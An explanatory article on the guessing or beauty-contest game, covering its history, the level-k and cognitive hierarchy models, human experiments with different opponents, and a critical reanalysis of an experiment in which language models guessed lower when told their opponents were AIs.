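# How language models vary their play by opponent in guessing and beauty-contest games

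## The guessing game and the models of limited reasoning

In the guessing game, or p-beauty contest, every player names a number, usually from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to p times the average of all the numbers wins a prize. All players know p in advance, and it is 2/3 in most experiments. The best number depends on what the others name, so a guess is some evidence of what the player expects them to do. Economists have used the game since the 1990s to study how people reason about other people's reasoning. More recently, researchers have given it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have told the models that their opponents were people, other AI systems or copies of themselves.

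### Rules and origin

*Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) set out the rules that most later work follows. Players choose numbers at the same time, without talking. The winner gets a fixed sum regardless of the winning number, tied winners share it, and everyone else gets nothing. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (Hahn, Goswami and Mela, 2014) gives an example with p at 3/4, in which five players name 5, 15, 20, 40 and 50. The average is 26 and three quarters of that is 19.5, so the player who named 20 is closest and wins.

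The "beauty contest" comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A sensible entrant ignores their own taste and tries to work out "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree, and believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees. His contest corresponds to p = 1, where any number is an equilibrium if everybody picks it. Nagel points out that an experimenter could not then tell one step of reasoning from the next. When p is below 1, each step leads to a different number.

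The number-guessing version predates Nagel's experiment. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* credits it to Alain Ledoux, chief editor of the French magazine *Jeux & Stratégie*. In 1981, 4,078 of the almost 15,000 entrants in a readers' competition had tied for first place, and Ledoux needed a tiebreaker. He asked them for a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000,000. The winner would be whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. Roth (2009), in *Nagel's guessing/beauty contest game*, reprints the result, an average of about 134.8 million, which put the target at 9 percent of the maximum. Economists came to the game by a different route, in which *Inspired and inspiring* (Nagel, Bühren and Frank, 2017) gives the central role to the game theorist Hervé Moulin, who had discussed it in a 1986 book. Nagel learned of it in a class where Roger Guesnerie played it with his students as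 a demonstration.

### Why perfectly rational players all choose 0

If p = 2/3 and players can name any real number from 0 to 100, the target cannot exceed 66.7, because the average cannot exceed 100. Naming 90 never does better than naming 66.7 and sometimes does worse, so 66.7 weakly dominates 90. The same reasoning applies to every number above 66.7, so a rational player rules them all out.

The next elimination depends on what a player believes about the others. If she thinks they are rational too, she expects nobody to choose a number above 66.7, so the target can be at most 44.4 and she rules out everything higher. If she also thinks the others regard one another as rational, the cap falls to 29.6, and further layers of the same belief lower it to 19.8, 13.2 and so on. After n rounds the cap is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ, which falls below 1 at the twelfth round. It never reaches 0 in a finite number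 of rounds, but 0 is the only number that survives every round. The full argument assumes what game theorists call common knowledge of rationality, which means that everybody is rational, everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end.

All players choosing 0 is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. To prove this, Nagel supposes that an equilibrium includes a positive number and lets k be the highest number chosen. Then p times the average is below k, and the player who chose k could improve their chances by choosing a smaller number. So no equilibrium can include a positive number. Everyone choosing 0 is stable because a lone player who chooses a higher number raises the target by only a fraction of that amount and loses.

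If players may name only whole numbers, the game with p = 2/3 has a second equilibrium, in which everybody names 1. The target is then 0.67, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so in a group of five or more a player who switches to 0 loses. An answer of 1 in a whole-number experiment can therefore be equilibrium play, as can an answer of 0. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) describes a contest in the *Financial Times* that allowed only whole numbers because the newspaper's lawyer thought decimals would make it a game of pure luck and hence illegal gambling.

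### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

People seldom play the equilibrium on a first try; laboratory averages usually fall between 20 and 35, according to Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. Nagel's explanation, which economists now call level-k reasoning, is that people start from a rough idea of what others will do, reply to it, and stop after a step or two. A level-0 player guesses without any strategy, so that level-0 guesses average 50. A level-1 player thinks that everybody else is level 0 and names two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player thinks that everybody else is level 1 and names 22.2. Level 3 gives 14.8, level 4 gives 9.9, and level k in general gives 50 × pᵏ. (Strictly, a player's own number also moves the average, so in a group of 15 the exact level-1 reply is 32.6. Nagel found no sign that her subjects worked this out.)

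Nagel's data roughly fit this pattern. She ran four sessions at p = 2/3 with a total of 67 people. In the first round, nobody chose 0. Almost half of the choices were near 33.3 or 22.2, with few in between, and at most about a tenth reflected three or more steps of reasoning. The newspaper contests, with about 7,900 entries, have peaks at the same two numbers and another at the equilibrium.

Level-k players hold the odd belief, though, that every opponent reasons exactly one level below them. A level-2 player, for example, is certain that nobody guesses at random. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and his co-authors, a player who takes k steps instead expects a mixture of opponents from every lower step, 0 to k − 1, in their true relative proportions. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution, so the share of players who take k steps is e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!, where τ (tau) is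 the average number of steps in the population.

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, who fit both models to the guesses of language models, give the case of τ = 1.5. A two-step player then expects 40 percent of the opponents to take no steps and 60 percent to take one. The average this player expects is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and two thirds of 40 is 26.7. A level-2 player in the same seat names 22.2. The gap widens quickly with depth, as the same arithmetic shows for p = 2/3 and a large group:

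| Steps of reasoning | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average guess) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 18.2 |
| no limit | 0 | 22.3 | 15.9 |

The bottom row matters most. In the cognitive hierarchy, a player who reasons without limit forms an accurate picture of the other players and chooses the number that beats them, rather than 0. That number is about 22 in a population with τ = 1.5, the value Camerer and colleagues propose as a working figure for new games. Against one set of Caltech students, for whom they estimate τ = 3, the same player would choose about 16, only because the opponents are different.

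Both models also assume that players are overconfident, in that no player expects an opponent to reason as far as they do. Camerer and colleagues tested a version with "self-awareness", meaning only that players allow for others who reason exactly as far as they do, and it fitted five data sets worse. The overconfidence assumption may be right for people in a laboratory, but it is harder to justify for a player that knows it faces copies of itself.

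Hahn and colleagues tested how many individuals reason this way. They treat the two models as special cases of a broader one, in which each player has their own starting point and beliefs about the mix of opponents. Whatever these are, the player's guess must be 0 when p is 0 and rise along a convex curve as p increases. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played at six values of p without learning any results in between. Only about 25 percent of them made guesses compatible with this pattern. The peaks in the crowd's guesses are real, but they don't show that the typical player reasons through levels.

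### Where level 0 comes from

Every other number in the level-k column depends on the 50 at the top, which is an assumption. Nagel chooses 50 because it is the average of a random choice and because it stands out. Camerer and colleagues call random play at step 0 "a placeholder assumption". They adopt it partly because it keeps their statistics from breaking down when somebody picks a number that no reasoning player would. Changing the starting number can change how many steps of reasoning are inferred from the same guess. A player who starts from 75 and takes two steps picks 33.3, as does a player who starts from 50 and takes one.

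In 2014 Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski published a method for observing the starting point directly. They put people in teams of two. Each member writes down a suggested number and a single message to persuade the partner to adopt it. After reading each other's messages, both enter a final number, and the computer picks one of the two for the team. The message is a player's only way to persuade the partner, so players have good reason to spell out their argument. Readers of the messages then record where each argument starts.

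Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the experiment with 72 students at the University of Virginia, more than a decade after the original. Thirty-five of them stated a readable belief about how unstrategic players guess, and those beliefs averaged 57.6, compared with 55.3 in 2014. Both averages are significantly above 50, perhaps because the 2/3 in the rules makes people think of a number in the sixties, as Burchardi and Penczynski suspected. Starting from 57.6 would move level 1 to 38.4 and level 2 to 25.6. Beliefs also varied more in the new sample than in the old one, and only 13 of the 35 were exactly 50.

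Wang and colleagues also compared these beliefs with what unstrategic players did. They classed 11 of the 72 students as level 0, and those students' suggestions averaged 49.8, not significantly different from what the others expected of them. With so few level-0 players, the test could have missed a fairly large mismatch. Beliefs and choices also matched in the 2014 data. They clearly differed in a variant of the 11–20 game, in which two players each request a sum of money and earn a bonus for just undercutting the other. In theory, level-0 players request the maximum of 20. The strategic players gave that choice a 70 percent probability, but only 39 percent of the level-0 players made it. Fifty therefore looks like a tolerable, if somewhat low, approximation for people in the guessing game, but it would need checking before being applied to other games or other kinds of player.

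### What a low guess can mean

A player could name 5 for different reasons. Reaching 5 from 50 takes between five and six levels of reasoning, so the player may be a very deep thinker. But a player who has heard that the opponents are clever, and so expects an average of 7.5, needs only one multiplication to get to 5. A player who once read that the answer is 0 may also name a number close to it without reasoning about the opponents at all, which is a serious possibility for language models trained on text about the game.

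Nagel's definition ties a player's depth of reasoning to their opinion of the other players, since a higher level means more strategic behaviour "paired with the belief that the other players are also more strategic". Her later rounds show that this opinion can change while depth stays the same. The same groups played four times and saw the results after each round. At p = 2/3, the median guess fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth. The players had learned what to expect of the others, but their most common depth, measured from the previous round's average, was still two steps. Counting levels down from 50 would make them seem to have become much deeper thinkers within 45 minutes.

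Ledoux's readers' opinion of the other players probably helped lower their guesses from the start. They had all solved a first round of puzzles and knew that everyone else had too, and the historical account that Roth quotes gives both facts as reasons for the low average. By contrast, a game theorist who can prove that 0 is the equilibrium may still name 20 at a party because, as Roth remarks, the person who cleverly picks 0 against ordinary people doesn't win.

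A 2016 proposal by Alaoui and Penta, described in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021), separates the limits of a player's own thinking from the player's beliefs about the opponents' thinking, and treats extra thought as taking effort and bringing a benefit. A single guess cannot identify both parts. The messages that Wang and colleagues collected suggest that numbers alone miss some of a player's reasoning. Across the guessing game and the 11–20 variant, depth inferred from people's numbers was uncorrelated (−0.02), while depth inferred from their messages had a weak positive correlation of around 0.26, which fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

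An experimenter who has only the numbers can still narrow down the explanations for a player's choice by changing the opponents while keeping the player and the rules fixed. If a player names 20 against one group and 5 against another, a difference in reasoning capacity cannot explain the change, and a memorised answer would most likely have been the same both times. The obvious candidates are then a difference in how the player expects the two groups to play and a difference in how much effort it puts into thinking about each.

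## How the best guess depends on who the opponents are

Whether a player should guess 20 against one group and 5 against another depends on what the two groups choose. If the first group averages 30 and the second 7.5, both guesses are correct, and accurate expectations would produce the 15-point gap between them. If both groups average 30, the guess of 5 is far too low. So a researcher needs to know the best guess against each opponent before calling a language model's treatment of different opponents shrewd or biased.

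### The guess that hits the target

Suppose a player expects the other n − 1 players to average m, and wants a number g that equals p times the average of all n numbers, including g itself. The numbers add up to (n − 1)m + g, so

g = p × [(n − 1)m + g] / n

Multiplying both sides by n and collecting the terms in g gives

g = p(n − 1)m / (n − p)

For p = 2/3 this becomes 2(n − 1)m / (3n − 2), the form that appears in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012). If the others average 30, the right guess is 17.1 in a group of three, 19.1 in a group of eight and 19.6 in a group of 18. It approaches 20 in very large groups, where one player's number hardly moves the average. Accounting for one's own number therefore matters mainly in small groups. In a group of three, a player who names 20 makes the target 17.8 and misses it by 2.2.

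A player who is sure of m can't do better than g, since a guess exactly on the target wins or ties however the other numbers are spread. A player who is unsure of m should choose the number most likely to be closest, which may differ slightly from g, but g is still a good approximation. In a large group, an error in m shifts the guess by two thirds as much, so a player who overestimates the average by 10 will guess about 6.7 too high.

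### Why the opponent is irrelevant in a two-player game

With two players and m = 30, the formula gives 15, but any other number below 30 would also win. The average of two numbers lies halfway between them and the target lies below the average, so the lower number is always closer to the target. Naming 0 beats every positive number and ties with another 0, so 0 weakly dominates every other number and the player doesn't need to judge the opponent's intelligence. Naming 10 against a professor and 30 against a child is therefore not a sensible adjustment in this game, because 0 is at least as good against either.

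With a third player, a guess of 0 is no longer guaranteed to win. If the other two guess 10 and 50, guessing 0 makes the target 13.3, and the player who guessed 10 wins.

In a large group, a positive guess could come from a player who hasn't found the equilibrium or from one who has found it but doubts that the others will play it. The two-player game removes this ambiguity, because doubt about the opponent is no reason to avoid 0. In *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, Grosskopf and Nagel (2007) gave this version to first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory. Only 13 of 132 chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. The students then stayed in the same pairs for ten rounds. By the end, 73.5 percent of those who saw their opponent's number after each round were choosing 0, compared with 26.1 percent of those who learned only whether they had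 won.

Another set of students played four rounds in a large group before switching to pairs, and they raised their numbers at the switch when they should have lowered them. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that the students' own limited reasoning, rather than doubts about other people, also explains most of the positive guesses in large groups. That seems right for untrained first-years, but less clearly so for people who know the theory.

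### What groups of people choose

A guess against human opponents should depend on who they are. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the averages from an earlier experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel, in which students and audiences at academic conferences on decision-making played in groups of 18. The table also includes other groups who played at p = 2/3. The student averages in the first two rows come from Agranov and colleagues, and the newspaper averages from Nagel and colleagues.

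| Group | Average guess | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel's students, first round | about 37 | about 25 |
| New York undergraduates, groups of 8 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| Students, groups of 18 | 29 | 19.3 |
| Readers of *Expansión* (Spanish business daily) | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| Readers of *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (German science monthly) | 22.1 | 14.7 |
| Conference audiences, groups of 18 | 19 | 12.7 |
| Readers of the *Financial Times* | 18.9 | 12.6 |

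To adjust accurately to different opponents, a player must change the guess by the right amount as well as in the right direction. A player who moves from the groups of 18 students to the conference audiences should lower the guess by between 6 and 7. A drop from 19 to 2 would be far too large, since 2 is the right guess only against a group that averages about 3.

Average guesses also depend on more than who is playing, so no single guess is best against all people, or even all students. The *Financial Times* illustrated its rules with an example in which 20 wins, and Nagel and colleagues suspect that this lowered the entries. Newspaper readers had a week or two to think, while many students had five minutes. A group's average also reflects what its members expect of one another, as well as how well they reason.

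People who know the theory can misjudge their opponents too. Nagel and colleagues took 50 comments from *Spektrum* readers who had explained why the reasoning leads to 0. Of these readers, 21 submitted a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 went higher to allow for less thorough opponents, but the average of all 50 was only 6, and the winning number was 14.7. Nagel and colleagues relate the choice of 0 to false consensus, the assumption that other people reason as you do. A school class in Göttingen worked out that the numbers keep shrinking forever, assumed that the magazine's readers were rather sophisticated, and submitted 0.0228623.

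Trying the game on other people first worked much better. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers reported running their own trial contest before entering, and about half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14 percent of all entrants. One of them collected guesses from 150 people on the internet, found a winning number of 14.81, submitted 14.2 and narrowly missed the prize.

### How people adjust to stronger and weaker opponents

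Agranov and colleagues tested whether people adjust to their opponents by keeping the type of player the same and changing the opposition. Comparing different groups of people can't show this, because the players differ as well. Ninety-one New York University undergraduates played one another in groups of eight for a $10 prize. Another 99 each played against seven economics graduate students who had already played and were described in the instructions as trained in such games. A further 85 each played against seven computers that picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random, against which the best guess is 31.8.

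Undergraduates guessed 35.1 on average against other undergraduates and 28.6 against graduate students. One in ten named a number below 1 against the graduate students, and none did against other undergraduates. The evidence for the overall shift is moderate. The difference was not significant at the usual threshold on a rank test (p = 0.078), though it was significant among players who took at least one step of reasoning.

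The average guess against the computers was 34.3, almost the same as against undergraduates, but the guesses were clustered much more tightly, with 49 percent between 30 and 37.

In a fourth experiment, 54 students at the University of British Columbia each named eight numbers, one for each mix of seven opponents from all computers to all graduates. The average fell from 38.6 to 30.8 as graduates replaced computers, but few students followed that pattern. About 43 percent lowered their number or kept it the same at each step, and their average fell from 34.3 against all computers to 16.2 against all graduates. Another 44 percent moved up and down erratically and averaged about 45 against both all computers and all graduates. Some 9 percent gave the same number every time. Asking for all eight numbers on one sheet could have prompted students to vary them, but the many erratic answers suggest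 that this effect was weak, and the results against all computers and all graduates resembled those of the separate groups in New York.

The formula gives 16.2 as the best guess against seven opponents who average 25.5. Agranov and colleagues note that the students were mistaken about what the graduates had chosen, so even those who adjusted in an orderly way didn't adjust accurately. The students also had to consider what the graduates believed, because the graduates had chosen their numbers knowing they faced one another.

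This experiment is also hard to fit into the level-k model, in which no player expects a cleverer opponent. Agranov and colleagues adjust the model by assuming that each undergraduate places the graduates one level above themselves. A level-2 student, who names 22 against fellow undergraduates, then expects the graduates to name 14 or 15 and replies with about 9.5. That choice appears two levels deeper, but the student has only assumed what the graduates will name and worked out one best reply.

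Other experiments link the failure to adjust to cognitive ability. Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, estimated the reasoning levels of people who played repeatedly and found that the more able players reasoned at higher levels when their opponents were more able. In the 2014 version of the paper, they also report that the less able players' average level did not respond to their opponents.

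Fehr and Huck (2016), in *Who knows it is a game?*, asked whether people realise that they are playing a game and so need to form beliefs about others. They measured players' cognitive ability and their beliefs about other players' ability. They report that below a threshold of cognitive ability, guesses ranged over the whole interval and did not correlate with players' beliefs about the others. Players above the threshold avoided numbers over 50 and responded strongly to those beliefs.

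An experiment by Georganas and colleagues, which Agranov and colleagues describe, does not fit this pattern. People played against a random opponent, the top scorer on a quiz of strategic intelligence, and the bottom scorer. Some adjusted to the stronger opponent, but neither quiz scores nor estimated levels predicted who would. It is safer to conclude that a large minority of people, perhaps half, do not adjust in any orderly way, and that ability explains part of this. A player whose guesses do not change with the opponent may be unable to work out a reply, or may expect the same numbers from everyone.

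Adjusting strongly to opponents also risks overrating them. Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues (2026), in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning*, model players who mostly see opponents that reason about as far as they do, as on a leaderboard that shows only nearby ranks. These players come to believe that the whole field is more sophisticated than it is, while their own depth of reasoning stays fixed.

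In a population with an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning, such a skewed view can make everyone play as if the average were 3. The deepest reasoners then guess about 16. Under the cognitive hierarchy, the target in that population would be about 21.6, so a player who stops after three steps and guesses 20.6 would beat them. This result is theoretical, but the *Spektrum* readers who knew the theory made the same kind of error, with an average guess of 6.

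Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) found in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* that students also lower their guesses against language models, averaging 23 compared with 29 against people. Whether this adjustment is accurate again depends on what the models choose.

### When the opponents are copies

Suppose eight copies of one program always give the same answer to the same question. If they all guess 50, the target is 33.3, every copy is equally far from it, and each gets an eighth of the prize. Each gets the same share if they all guess 20, 0 or any other number, so theory does not require a lower guess against exact copies than against other opponents.

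The proof that everyone choosing 0 is the only equilibrium assumes that one player can change their number while the others keep theirs. If seven copies stayed at 50, the eighth could move to 31.8 and take the whole prize. But an exact copy cannot move alone, because whatever leads it to 31.8 leads the other seven there too, and they all tie again. Decision theorists disagree about whether a player should treat its copies' choices as fixed or as moving with its own. If it treats them as fixed, it has a reason to go below any positive number and will settle only at 0, whereas if it treats them as linked, it has no reason to prefer any number.

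Level-k reasoning alone gives no best guess for players who believe that everyone reasons exactly as far as they do. It needs a further assumption, and one candidate is common knowledge that everybody can eliminate dominated numbers, which leads to 0. Agranov and colleagues point out that their graduate students knew only that they faced other graduate students, "not that they were all intellectual clones", so each could still think the others reasoned one step less.

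Copies of a language model can answer the same prompt differently, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. If eight copies name random numbers between 25 and 35, the target is near 20 and the copy with the lowest number wins. If one copy could lower its number while the others kept choosing from that range, its best guess would be about 19. But if all eight reason this way, they all name about 19, and repeating the reasoning lowers their guesses to 12, then 8, and on towards 0.

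The copies gain nothing by all guessing lower. Because they use the same method, each has a one-in-eight chance of winning before the numbers are drawn, whether the range is 25 to 35 or 0 to 10. Random variation breaks the tie, but it gives a player a reason to guess lower only if that player treats its own choice as separate from its copies' choices.

A prompt that leaves room for even one different opponent gives copies a reason to choose 0 that exact copies playing alone do not have. Suppose seven copies name x and one outsider names y. The target, two-thirds of the average, is (7x + y)/12. An outsider below x wins if the midpoint between x and y is above the target, which simplifies to 5y > x. So the outsider beats the copies by naming anything between x/5 and x, and loses outside that range. If the copies name 50, the winning range is 10 to 50, and an outsider who picks at random from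 0 to 100 beats them 40 percent of the time. If they name 10, the chance falls to 8 percent. If they name 0, the outsider can at best tie, by also naming 0. Because the copies act as one player against the outsider, 0 is weakly dominant as their shared choice, much as it is in the two-player game.

This limits what we can infer from a model that names 20 against people and 5 against copies of itself. If it names 5 because it expects its copies to average 7.5, it is treating them as strong opponents it can outthink by one step, rather than as copies that will choose the same number. Only 0 both matches the copies' choice and hits the target.

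A guess of 0 is also hard to interpret. The player may believe that its copies are fully rational, may be guarding against an outsider, or may be repeating the textbook answer. It need not rate its own reasoning above other people's. Naming 30 against exact copies is not a mistake, because all eight players would name 30, miss the target of 20 by 10, and each win exactly as much as if they had all named 0.

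## An experiment that told 28 models they faced people, other AIs or AIs like themselves

In November 2025 Kyung-Hoon Kim published an experiment that varied only the opponents. He gave the 2/3 game to 28 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and told each of them, in separate runs, that it faced humans, other AI models, or AI models like itself. Most named about 20 against humans and a much lower number, often 0, against AIs. Kim concluded that these models are self-aware, and that they consider themselves more rational than other AIs and other AIs more rational than people. The economist Tyler Cowen posted the abstract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the paper's title, *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025).

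The models played very differently when told they faced people than when told they faced AIs, and this difference holds when checked against Kim's model-by-model figures. The difference between "other AIs" and "AIs like you" is small and much less certain, and the claim that models rank themselves first depends on it.

### Three prompts and three profiles

Each model received three prompts that differed only in how they described the opponents. There were no real opponents. Each run was one question to one model, and Kim didn't enter the guesses in a contest. He ran each prompt 50 times per model, for a total of 4,200 runs (28 × 3 × 50). The prompts told the model to take a deep breath, think step by step and answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. Kim has published the guess, full response and model settings for every run.

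The paper's abstract calls the AI opponents "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but the results section quotes "advanced AI models" and "advanced AI models like you". If the prompts called the AIs "advanced" but the people only "humans", part of the difference in how the models played against people and AIs may be a response to being told that the opponents are good. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, undergraduates guessed lower when the instructions described their human opponents as trained. A version of the first prompt with "expert human players" would separate the effect of being told that opponents are skilled from the effect of being told that they are AIs.

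Kim summarises each model by its median guess under each label. He then checks whether the differences could be chance with a permutation test, which shuffles two sets of 50 guesses together 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ by as much as the real ones. The medians and the tests sort the models into three profiles:

- *Quick Nash convergence*: the median is 0 against both kinds of AI and significantly higher against humans.
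- *Graded differentiation*: the median is highest against humans, lower against other AIs, and lower still or equal against AIs "like you". Both differences from the human prompt must be significant. The difference between the two AI prompts need not be.
- *Absent or anomalous*: everything else. This includes models that guess the same against everyone and models that guess higher against AIs "like you" than against other AIs.

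Kim counts every model in the first two profiles as self-aware and every model in the third as not self-aware.

### What the models guessed

Twelve models converge on 0 and nine differentiate by degrees, so 21 of the 28 pass Kim's test. The median model among those 21 guesses 20 against humans and 0 under both AI labels. The table gives a few examples of how much the models vary. Each cell shows the median of a model's runs, with the mean in brackets.

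| Model | Kim's profile | Humans | Other AIs | AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | Nash convergence | 21.8 (21.29) | 0 (0.42) | 0 (0.01) |
| gpt-4.1 | Nash convergence | 22 (20.82) | 0 (5.10) | 0 (0.86) |
| claude-opus-4 | Graded | 19 (18.70) | 8.25 (8.72) | 3.25 (4.78) |
| gpt-4o | Graded | 22 (20.66) | 15 (12.58) | 11 (11.62) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Absent | 50 (45.16) | 50 (46.82) | 50 (45.38) |
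| gpt-4.1-nano | Anomalous | 0 (3.46) | 0 (0.10) | 0 (0.28) |
| gemini-2.0-flash | Anomalous | 16 (16.66) | 10 (11.80) | 10.5 (11.91) |
| gemini-2.0-flash-lite | Anomalous | 15 (16.06) | 3 (7.64) | 15 (13.88) |

gpt-5 behaves almost like a switch. It names about 22 when the prompt mentions humans and 0 when it mentions AIs, with hardly any variation between runs. claude-opus-4 moves down in steps. If its guesses are best replies in a large group, it expects people to average 28.5, other AIs 12.4 and models like itself 4.9.

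Among the models that ignore the label, gpt-3.5-turbo has a median guess of 50, claude-3-haiku 33 and claude-3-5-haiku 22, which are the guesses for level 0, level 1 and level 2. Each of these models seems to take a fixed number of reasoning steps whoever it faces. gpt-4.1-nano typically guesses 0 against everyone, which is the textbook equilibrium, but it fails Kim's test because a model must change its guess to pass. Kim describes this as strategic play without any modelling of the opponent.

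The AI-attribution gap is a model's guess against humans minus its guess against other AIs. The self-label gap is its guess against other AIs minus its guess against AIs "like you". Across the 21 models that pass, the AI-attribution gap averages about 15.6 points and the self-label gap averages 1.15, based on the medians in Kim's per-model table.

### Kim's interpretation

Kim defines functional self-awareness as the capacity to reason differently depending on the type of opponent, and says that he isn't measuring consciousness or subjective experience. He interprets the AI-attribution gap as the degree to which a model believes that AIs are more rational than people, and the self-label gap as self-preference, meaning that the model ranks itself above AIs in general. He thinks it unlikely that the models are merely reacting to the wording, because 21 models show the same order and "like you"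 moves the guess further than "AI" does alone.

He also argues that self-awareness emerges as models become more capable, since the models that fail are mostly old or small. He discusses the implications for people working with AI, and worries that self-aware models will discount human input.

In a one-sentence comment on Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that he disagreed with Kim's terminology, specifically the word "self-aware", but found the results interesting. He gave no reasons. An economist would understandably hesitate over the word, since Agranov and colleagues' undergraduates also chose differently for different opponents, and nobody took that as a sign that they had become self-aware. Kim's data can't settle whether a test of this kind can measure self-awareness at all, but the ranking is a numerical claim that can be checked.

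Kim lists three limitations. He used one game, and the results may not carry over to other tasks. Models that already name 0 against other AIs can't go lower against AIs like themselves, so the game can't measure self-preference in them. The results may also depend on the exact phrase "like you", on the JSON format or on the instruction to think step by step, none of which he varied. He says that finding out whether the ranking generalises will require testing other wordings.

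### The ranking depends on which models count

Kim classes a model as self-aware only if its median guess against AIs "like you" is no higher than its median guess against other AIs. Kim then tests whether the models that meet this condition, as a group, guess lower against AIs "like you". Selecting the models this way made a positive result almost certain.

Even if the words "like you" had no effect, chance would give some models a slightly higher median under one AI label and some under the other. The sorting rule would keep only the first group, so the average gap among the remaining models would be positive.

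Kim also observes that all 21 models guess lower against AIs than against humans, but he selected those 21 because they did so.

Two models fail only because their guesses against the two kinds of AI are in the wrong order. The first, gemini-2.0-flash, guesses 16 against humans and 10 against other AIs, a highly significant difference. Its effect size, the gap measured against the run-to-run variation, is 1.03, larger than for gpt-4, gpt-4-turbo or claude-3-opus, which all pass. But its median against AIs "like you" is 10.5, half a point too high, so Kim classes it as lacking self-awareness. The second, gemini-2.0-flash-lite, guesses 15 against humans, 3 against other AIs and 15 against AIs like itself. Kim describes this as broken self-reference and attributes it to the model's small size, which may be right. The rise from 3 to 15 is also the largest effect of the words "like you" in the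 experiment, and it is in the opposite direction to the one his ranking requires.

Including all 28 models changes the result. The next calculation is not in Kim's paper, but anyone can repeat it using his per-model table. The t values come from paired t-tests with one pair of guesses per model, and a value above about 2 is statistically significant by the usual standard.

| Models included | AI-attribution gap (medians) | Self-label gap (medians) | t | Self-label gap (means) | t |
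|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 21 that pass | 15.6 | 1.15 | 3.0 | 1.74 | 5.3 |
| All except gemini-2.0-flash-lite | 12.5 | 0.91 | 2.9 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| All 28 | 12.4 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 2.9 |

The AI-attribution gap shrinks by about three points but remains very large, with a t value of 8.3 across all 28 models. Tested individually, 23 of the 28 guess significantly lower against other AIs than against humans, two more than Kim counted. Even a reader who doubts everything else in the paper has good reason to accept that most of these models respond strongly to whether their opponents are called "humans" or "AI models".

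The self-label gap in medians falls to less than half a point and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Most of that fall comes from one model, gemini-2.0-flash-lite. Without it, the gap rises back to 0.91, so a defender of Kim could say that a single odd model is hiding a real tendency.

Ten of the 28 models have a lower median against AIs "like you" than against other AIs, two have a higher one, and 16 have the same median under both labels. A ten-to-two split is more lopsided than chance would usually produce. But the tests treat the models as 28 independent cases, which they clearly aren't. For example, gpt-5, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano come from one company and one generation, so any habit they share should count as less than three separate pieces of evidence.

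Telling models that the other players are AIs "like you" probably lowers guesses a little in many of them. Kim calls the effect moderate, based on a standardised effect size of 0.60. That figure is the average gap divided by how much the gap varies between models, and the variation is small partly because twelve models have a gap of exactly 0. The effect is about one point on the game's 100-point scale.

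### A miscount in the summary figures

The paper gives the total gap between humans and AIs "like you" as 16.27. The total should equal the sum of the other two gaps, but 15.6 and 1.15 add up to 16.75.

The 16.27 most likely comes from a calculation with 22 models. Adding gemini-2.0-flash to the 21 gives average gaps of 15.21 and 1.08 and a total of 16.28. One version of the paper gives 15.20, 1.07 and 16.27, which match to within the table's rounding. That version also reports its t-tests with 21 degrees of freedom, which is correct for 22 models rather than 21. A figure in the appendix labels the absent or anomalous group as six models and omits gemini-2.0-flash, while the tables list seven. Kim seems to have moved this model from the self-aware group to the other one without updating everything that depended on it.

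Kim also writes that eight of the 21 models have a positive self-label gap in medians, but his table shows nine, the same nine as in the graded profile. A caption gives 100 runs per prompt, but the rest of the paper gives 50.

None of these slips changes the overall conclusion, and the nine support Kim's case slightly more than the eight. The history of gemini-2.0-flash matters somewhat because it shows that one classification was borderline. The headline result could easily have been 22 self-aware models instead of 21, with one of the 22 having its ranking in the wrong order.

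### Twelve models at the floor

The twelve models that converge on 0 cannot show a self-label gap in their medians, so Kim compares their means. Eleven of the twelve have a higher mean against other AIs than against AIs "like you". The exception, o1, averages 0.00 under both labels. Adding the nine graded models brings the count to 20 of 21, which Kim presents as further evidence of self-preference.

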